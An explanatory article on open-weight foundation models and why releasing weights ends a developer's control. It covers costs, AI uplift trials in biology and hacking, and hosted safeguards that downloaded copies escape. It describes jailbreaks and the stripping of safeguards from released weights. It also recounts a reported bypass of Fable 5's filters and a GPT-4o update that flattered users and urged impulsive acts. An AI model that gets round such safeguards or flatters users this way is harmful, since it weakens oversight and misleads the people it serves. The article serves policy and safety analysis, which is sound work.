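# Foundation models and the problem of controlling use after open release

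## Foundation models, weights and open release

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model that a developer trains once, on a very broad body of data, and that people can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, and most coding assistants and image generators run on foundation models. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file that anyone can download. Developers who publish a model give up most of the ordinary means of controlling what people do with a product, because of how companies build these models and what the file contains.

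### From training data to a file of numbers

Nearly all current foundation models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing units, where each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. The training software runs through a very large number of examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. What the finished model can do depends on the final values of its weights, since programmers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry.

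Pretraining is the first stage and needs the most computing power. The model repeatedly guesses a hidden word in a sentence, and its weights are corrected using the actual word. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BERT, an early language model trained this way. Because the text itself supplies the correct answers, nobody has to label anything by hand, and a developer can train on a large part of the public internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

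Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data, and it adjusts the same weights in the same way. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The developer also uses fine-tuning, together with methods that reward good answers and penalise bad ones, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone who has the weights, some data and enough hardware can use the same procedure to train the model further.

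The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into its architecture (the plan of the layers), its parameters (chiefly the weights) and the inference code that runs it. The plan and the code are comparatively short, and the weights are produced by training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. The open-weight models available in late 2026 range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters is a download of about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which still fits on a portable disk, though running it at a useful speed takes a server full of expensive chips.

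Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the model, and has to build any surrounding system themselves. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI built around several models, with a chat interface, web access and processing of the content that passes through.

### Why "foundation"

The term "foundation model" comes from a 2021 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. They defined it as a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. "Downstream" refers to everything that happens to a model after its developer has finished with it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying technology was decades old, but the way researchers used it had changed. Before about 2019, researchers commonly built a separate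 system for each language task, and afterwards they adapted one of a handful of large models.

The researchers considered other names. "Language model" was too narrow, since the same approach already worked on images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before it is much use. "Foundation" conveyed this, as well as how much other people would build on top. It also carried a warning, because a building is only as sound as its foundation, and the researchers said plainly that they could not tell whether these foundations were trustworthy.

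Bommasani and colleagues called the reliance of many applications on the same few models "homogenization". If thousands of applications rest on one model, an improvement to that model can benefit all of them at once, but the adapted models also "blindly" inherit its flaws, such as a bias against some group of people or a weakness that attackers can exploit. Bommasani and colleagues thought this especially risky when combined with emergence, meaning that a model's abilities arise from training without anyone designing them. GPT-3, for example, turned out to be able to pick up a new task from a description in the prompt, though nobody had specifically trained it to do so. The developer of such a model may therefore not know which abilities and flaws the adapted models will inherit.

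Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, hosts many derivatives, which are models made by modifying, compressing or merging released weights. Constellation Research, quoting the site's summer 2026 report, puts the number of derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By December the number had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that most American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones.

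Many of the 170,000 derivatives are the same model in a smaller or more convenient format, so the number of distinct products is far lower. Downloads are also highly concentrated. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the site's model repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads, while those with more than 100 billion, which worry people most, account for just 1%.

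### From internal use to full release

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". The scale below follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as the example of full release.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted, through an app | Use the model through the operator's own interface | Midjourney v7 |
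| Hosted, through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the operator's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it, under a restrictive licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
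| Full release | All of this for any purpose | OLMo |

The steps are very unequal. Moving from an app to an API gives the user more convenience, but the operator's machines still do all the computing, and the operator can refuse a request or close an account. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary where the weights become public, because the developer's operational control ends there. Releasing the data and code as well matters a great deal to researchers but little to someone who only wants to run the model.

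Many people who use open-weight models never download the weights. Instead, they send requests to a company that has downloaded them and runs the model as a service, often through a broker such as OpenRouter, which connects users to hundreds of models from dozens of providers. These people are using a hosted model, but the host may have no connection to the developer. This kind of use has grown fast. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also routes AI requests, showing that open-weight models rose from 7% of traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover only one routing service, whose customers are mostly software builders, and exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

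### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

Journalists, companies and many researchers call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the term has the stricter meaning that the author publishes the human-readable source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative extended the idea to AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which kept the same four freedoms. It was harder to decide what must be released with a model so that people can exercise those freedoms in practice.

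The Open Source Initiative approached its definition of open source AI by asking how someone would fix a faulty system. With an ordinary program, a programmer reads the source code, finds the mistake and corrects it. Weights cannot be read this way, and someone who has only the weights can run the model and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, but cannot inspect the data and code that produced it or repeat the training with a correction. The definition therefore requires developers to publish the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and detailed information about the training data.

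According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, the requirement for training data is a complete list, plus the actual dataset "when allowed". The Open Source Initiative defends not requiring the full dataset by arguing that training data are not equivalent to source code, because practitioners who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the data. Not everyone accepts this, and Bengio and colleagues note continuing disagreement about which components a developer must release and whether any limits on use are compatible with the open-source label.

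The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, backs a graded alternative. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) breaks a model's development into 17 components, including code, datasets and documentation, and rates a release on how many of them are public and whether their licences are truly open. The lowest of its three classes, Class III or "Open Model", covers the minimum needed to use the model. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the software behind it, and Class I, "Open Science", requires every component under an open licence.

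Most well-known releases do not reach the top level of either standard. The OSPO Alliance lists OLMo and the research model Pythia as examples of open source AI, and Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as systems that do not comply. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases that found none with the data recipe the Initiative asks for, although the ten-point checklist printed beside that finding is the Initiative's older one for software. Full releases exist, but most are not of top-ranked models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code for a national model.

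Licences add to the confusion about which models are open. Meta's Llama licence restricts use, but its newer Muse Glimmer is under the permissive Apache licence that many software projects use. The Chinese company Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) discusses the complaint of "openwashing", which is marketing a model as open source when its licence is restrictive. The complaint seems fair, but the distinction between open-source and restrictive licences matters less for control than one might expect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats a release as open even if only the weights are published. Withholding the data makes a model harder to audit but does not stop others from running or altering it.

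### Who publishes weights, and why

As of late 2026, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Among Western developers, Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, and the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, credits three weeks of extra training before the release with improving the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. The chipmaker Nvidia has the Nemotron series, and the start-up Thinking Machines has the Inkling models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2, but like Anthropic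 it keeps its strongest models hosted, and these remain some months ahead of the open-weight ones.

Releasing expensive models for free can help a company sell its other products. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud-computing business, treated openness as "an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy", in the words of Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. It released Qwen in many sizes so that other people's products would come to depend on it. Nvidia and its rival AMD each uploaded more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation. Many of these models are optimised for the makers' own chips, and 华尔街见闻 relays Hugging Face's view that the models also serve to demonstrate the hardware.

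Competition also pushes companies to release open models. After DeepSeek's open release won worldwide attention in January 2025, other Chinese companies followed. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued for lower American barriers to open models so that they can compete with the Chinese ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer also meets demand for models that run on a person's own computer with a single graphics card, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Customers like open weights because they are often cheaper and let them keep confidential data on their own premises.

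Some developers also give public-spirited reasons. The Allen Institute built OLMo to advance the scientific study of language models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from China's state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online, presents such releases as a way to bring affordable AI to less developed countries. A state agency has its own interest in describing them that way, but the benefit may still be real. Open release is harder financially for a company with nothing else to sell. Hedlin notes that some open-weight labs report trouble raising capital because investors look less favorably on a business whose main product is free.

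A developer's motive for releasing a model's weights doesn't affect what happens afterwards. The developer decides once, based on what it knows about the model at the time. After that, anyone who has the weights can decide how to use them, as often as they like and without asking permission. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can release the weights of a hosted model whenever it chooses but cannot take them back.

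## How a general model lowers the cost of advanced capability

The developer of a foundation model pays for pretraining once. After an open release, everyone else starts from the finished weights and pays only to adapt and run them, which costs far less. The effect on what people can do is harder to establish, and most of the good evidence comes from trials in biology.

### Pretraining once, adapting many times

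A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Software splits text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. For each token, the model uses each weight in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens:

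6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Now suppose that someone downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 long novels:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

Pretraining a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning the same model on 100 million. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. A single H100 would need about 500 years for the pretraining and about 29 hours for the fine-tuning.

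Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of memory. It stores several extra numbers for each weight, around 16 bytes per weight in total, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, or fourteen H100s. Many people avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the original weights are stored at 4 bits each, they take up 35 gigabytes, and training can fit on one H100.

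Fine-tuning is cheap because it builds on what the model has already learned. A hundred million tokens can be enough to train a capable model in a new style or a specialised task, but are far too few to produce such a model from random weights.

Some of the training after pretraining is also expensive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token, so only those count when estimating the computation. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.3 million hours on an H100. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. This stage used 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for about seven million chip-hours,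 so it probably took more chip time than pretraining. Anyone who downloads Beam gets the results of both stages for free.

### The cost of running a model

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits therefore needs about 15 gigabytes. That fits on one high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves room for the model's working record of the conversation.

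Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which need about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user who described running the model said the actual file is 1.56 terabytes. The user spread it over sixteen H200 chips in two servers. It took 13 minutes to start and produced about 17 tokens per second for a single request, roughly three times as fast as most people read. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens per second.

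A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can also hold the model, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell machine of this kind as compatible. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips in its announcement (Kimi, 2026) because larger groups serve many users more efficiently. So a well-funded laboratory or criminal group could run Kimi K3 privately, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer could not.

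Kimi K3 needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests. Like Beam, it is a "mixture of experts", meaning that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few for each token. Kimi K3 picks 16 out of 896, so it uses only 104 billion parameters per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. This design makes a model cheap to run for a company with many customers, but it helps a private user less, because that user still has to buy or rent enough memory for the whole model.

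Most people pay a host by the token instead. The figures below come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated what hacking work cost at July 2026 prices. A range run is one attempt to break into a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The other tasks each test a narrower skill, and AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved every time.

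| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One solved task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One solved task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

Price per solved task is a fairer comparison than price per range run, because it compares models that did the same work. A range run costs money however far the model gets, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the Claude models. Per solved task, GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper.

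These are also the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 is about one cent per million tokens, and caching probably explains much of this low rate. An agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, resends its whole history at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed. Moonshot, for example, charges $3.00 per million new input tokens for Kimi K3 but $0.30 for repeated ones.

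### Moving capability to smaller machines

Quantisation, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory by three quarters, from 60 gigabytes to 15 for the 30-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits, each weight is rounded to one of sixteen levels, usually with a scaling factor shared across each small block of weights.

Rounding introduces errors, which matter more in models that reason at length before answering, because an early mistake can carry through the later steps. Moonshot dealt with this in an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by simulating the rounding during the last stages of training so that the weights adjusted to it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It did the same with Kimi K3, so the 4-bit version is the original and there is no larger, more accurate version to compress. For other models, volunteers often publish quantised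 versions soon after release.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers to many prompts. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also record the probability it gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone because it shows which alternatives were nearly as likely. The student can learn good solutions without repeating the trial and error that went into training the teacher. DeepSeek released six students of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

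Student models tend to do best on the kinds of task that the teacher's answers covered. A small model can also store fewer facts, so it may reason well about algebra but know little about an obscure virus. Distillation does not require open weights, since a hosted model's answers can serve as training data. The operator of a hosted model can look for customers who collect answers on a large scale, but nobody can watch for this when the teacher runs on a private machine.

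The cost of a task can fall even when the model's weights stay the same. Agents depend on software, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and instructions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute improved the scaffold for its hacking tests. The new version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the earlier one needed. The cost of a task on release day is therefore a poor guide to its cost a year later, and a developer who releases weights can't predict how good other people's scaffolds will become.

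### One group's work, many people's tool

How much someone can do with downloaded weights depends on their skill and equipment. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, distinguish four types of actor. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on existing software, including published "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools for LoRA and model editing. Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have the expertise, private data and computing power of a model developer.

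A hosted service can try to tell these groups apart and treat them differently, whereas an open release reaches all four at once. The groups also affect each other, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without special skill. As in pretraining, one group does the difficult work, and copying it costs almost nothing. If a team spends $20,000 altering a model that 10,000 people download, the cost is two dollars per user.

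Beneficial adaptations also reach people who could not have made them. When a university group adapts a model to a neglected language, speakers of that language get a tool that most of them could not have built alone. A hospital can use a model adapted for medicine without employing anyone who knows how to train one.

Tse and colleagues add that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so they think the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right for people who run the model themselves. But these requirements offer less protection if a group alters a large model and then sells access to it, or distils it into a model that can run on a laptop, because ordinary users would then need neither the computing power nor the expertise.

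However, a derivative model doesn't give its users the judgement of the people who made it. If it produces a laboratory procedure with a wrong step, a novice may follow the step where an expert might notice the error.

### What novices achieve with and without AI

Researchers call the improvement a model brings to people's performance "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. Most of the careful studies are in biology, because of concern that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

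The first studies found little evidence that general models help people create biological threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two of them. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in their answers about creating biological threats, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, a policy research institute, asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a language model.

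Later models produced much larger effects on written and computer-based tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, worked through sets of written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could switch between several leading models of mid-2025. The most complex tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

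Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with an expert score, though this comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants evidently got less out of the models than they could have.

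AISI found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Participants with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with those who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the result would imply about 54% in the AI group, which is 2.7 times the success rate, not 4.7 times.

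The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols and no training beyond safety and the use of AI. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

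Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

There are some signs that AI helped with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical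 task, but the range around this estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) collected predictions of the trial's outcome from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. A post by one of the trial's organisers for the evaluation group METR (2026) reports that most of the forecasters and experts had not expected the result, and that several people revised their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards.

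Smaller trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compares earlier studies. In one laboratory trial, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift among eight participants. The results of another, with ten participants, leaned in favour of AI, but the trial was too small to support a conclusion. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no numbers for this. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

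### Knowledge, skill, materials and intent

The on-screen studies and the laboratory trial are compatible because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could work out an answer, and AISI tested whether they could write a workable plan. People in the laboratory trial also had to keep cells alive for weeks, handle small volumes accurately and notice when something had gone wrong. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

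The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA-assembly task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right materials.

METR's post raises the possibility that such trials understate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. About 40% of the participants in this trial never showed the models a picture of their experiment. The models also date from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a stocked laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and biological materials, some of which suppliers control, even if a model explained what to buy.

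These trials also don't measure intent. The organisers gave people a goal and observed how far they got, so the trials don't show how many people would choose a harmful goal, or would give up when the work became tedious. Experts may matter more than novices, since they already have the hands-on skill and can spot a model's errors. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

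Hacking requires less manual skill than biology. An AI agent can run the commands itself and mostly needs software and an internet connection, so a novice can hand over the whole task instead of following instructions. The gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and being able to do it is therefore probably much narrower than in biology. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show that the same attacks would work against a well-protected company.

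Good trials are slow compared with model releases. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were working. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model, so that companies can strengthen their safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. It notes that this works only if a release is reversible. The operator of a hosted model can still tighten its safeguards after the results arrive, but a developer who has published the weights can apply the lessons only to its next model.

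## Controls that depend on hosting the model

A company that hosts a model can check, refuse, record or change anything that passes through its computers. Researchers call these protections system-level safeguards because they operate outside the model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists most of them and points out that a developer loses all of them for any downloaded copy.

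### What each control needs

An identity check requires an access point that users can't bypass and some evidence of who they are, such as a payment card, a passport or an employer's confirmation. Anthropic used a strict version for Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026 only to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. A check establishes only the facts it was designed to verify. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. A developer can also require people to fill in a form before downloading a model, but they can then pass copies to others who haven't, and a permissive licence allows them to.

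A rate limit caps the number of requests that one customer can send in an hour or a day. Its effectiveness depends on the host's identity checks, because someone with fifty accounts can send fifty times as many requests. Rate limits hinder misuse that requires many requests, such as trying thousands of prompts until one gets past a filter, or collecting answers to distil a rival model. Someone running a downloaded copy is limited only by their hardware.

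Input and output filters are usually smaller AI models, called classifiers, that screen what users send and what the model produces. They need to sit between the user and the model. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public, has filters for certain cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests. The system hands these requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic set the cyber filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

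A filter is a separate program, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release with a model but trivial to disable. Much can depend on them, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it would in effect have published Mythos as well, apart from any refusals trained into the weights.

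Usage monitoring can detect patterns that no single request reveals. A request to find a bug in some code is routine, but a series of them aimed at one hospital's network software is not. The host has to keep records to see such a series. Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days, a change that carried "real costs" for the company, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When a model runs on a private machine, the prompts and answers stay there, and the developer doesn't even know how many people use the model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests inflate the figure. But a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download to the count.

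Account bans depend on monitoring to find abusers and on identity checks to recognise them if they return. Running a downloaded model requires no account, so a ban can't stop it. A host can ban people who use an open-weight model through its service, but they can then switch to another host. OpenRouter's page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, lists several companies that serve the model.

A company can patch a hosted model for everyone at once by changing the weights, the filters or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A patch can also loosen a control. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained the filter to let through more harmless questions. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each person with a copy has to hear about it and choose to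 install it, and people who prefer the faulty version won't install the new one.

Withdrawing a model is technically the simplest control for a host, which only has to stop answering requests. A developer can also delete an open-weight model from Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues accept that deletion can make a model much less accessible, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

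### Two withdrawals and a permanent release

The next three cases involve the same kinds of company and very different powers to act after release.

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Hosted by OpenAI | Hosted by Anthropic | Open-weight, from OpenAI |
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 5 August 2025 |
| Reason to withdraw | Excessive flattery and agreement | Government order after a reported way round Fable 5's filters | None that led to a recall |
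| Withdrawal | Rollback began 28 April and took about a day | 12 June, within hours | Not possible for existing copies |
| Afterwards | Users back on the earlier version | Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new filter | Copies remain in use |

GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

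OpenAI's tests before launch missed the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started restoring the old version on Monday. The episode lasted about five days. If OpenAI had published the update as a file instead, people who disliked the new behaviour could have gone back to an older file, but OpenAI could not have switched anyone else back.

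Hosting also helped cause the problem, because it let OpenAI change the model people were using, which it could not have done to downloaded copies. OpenAI replaced the model in two days and, expecting a subtle change, did not announce it in advance.

Anthropic withdrew its models after a US government order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After the government learned of their report, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Since Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, it disabled both models for everyone.

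The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic described the bypass as a narrow technique that revealed minor flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the shutdown removed very little of the capability that had caused the alarm, because no order to Anthropic could remove Kimi from other people's machines.

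The legal basis was also unclear. Formally, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers a model's weights the clearest fit for such controls. But the weights had never left Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to say Anthropic "released" the technology to a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply without ever seeing the weights or the code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global,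 2026).

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the controls stayed in place for everyone else, and Fable 5 remained restricted. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day.

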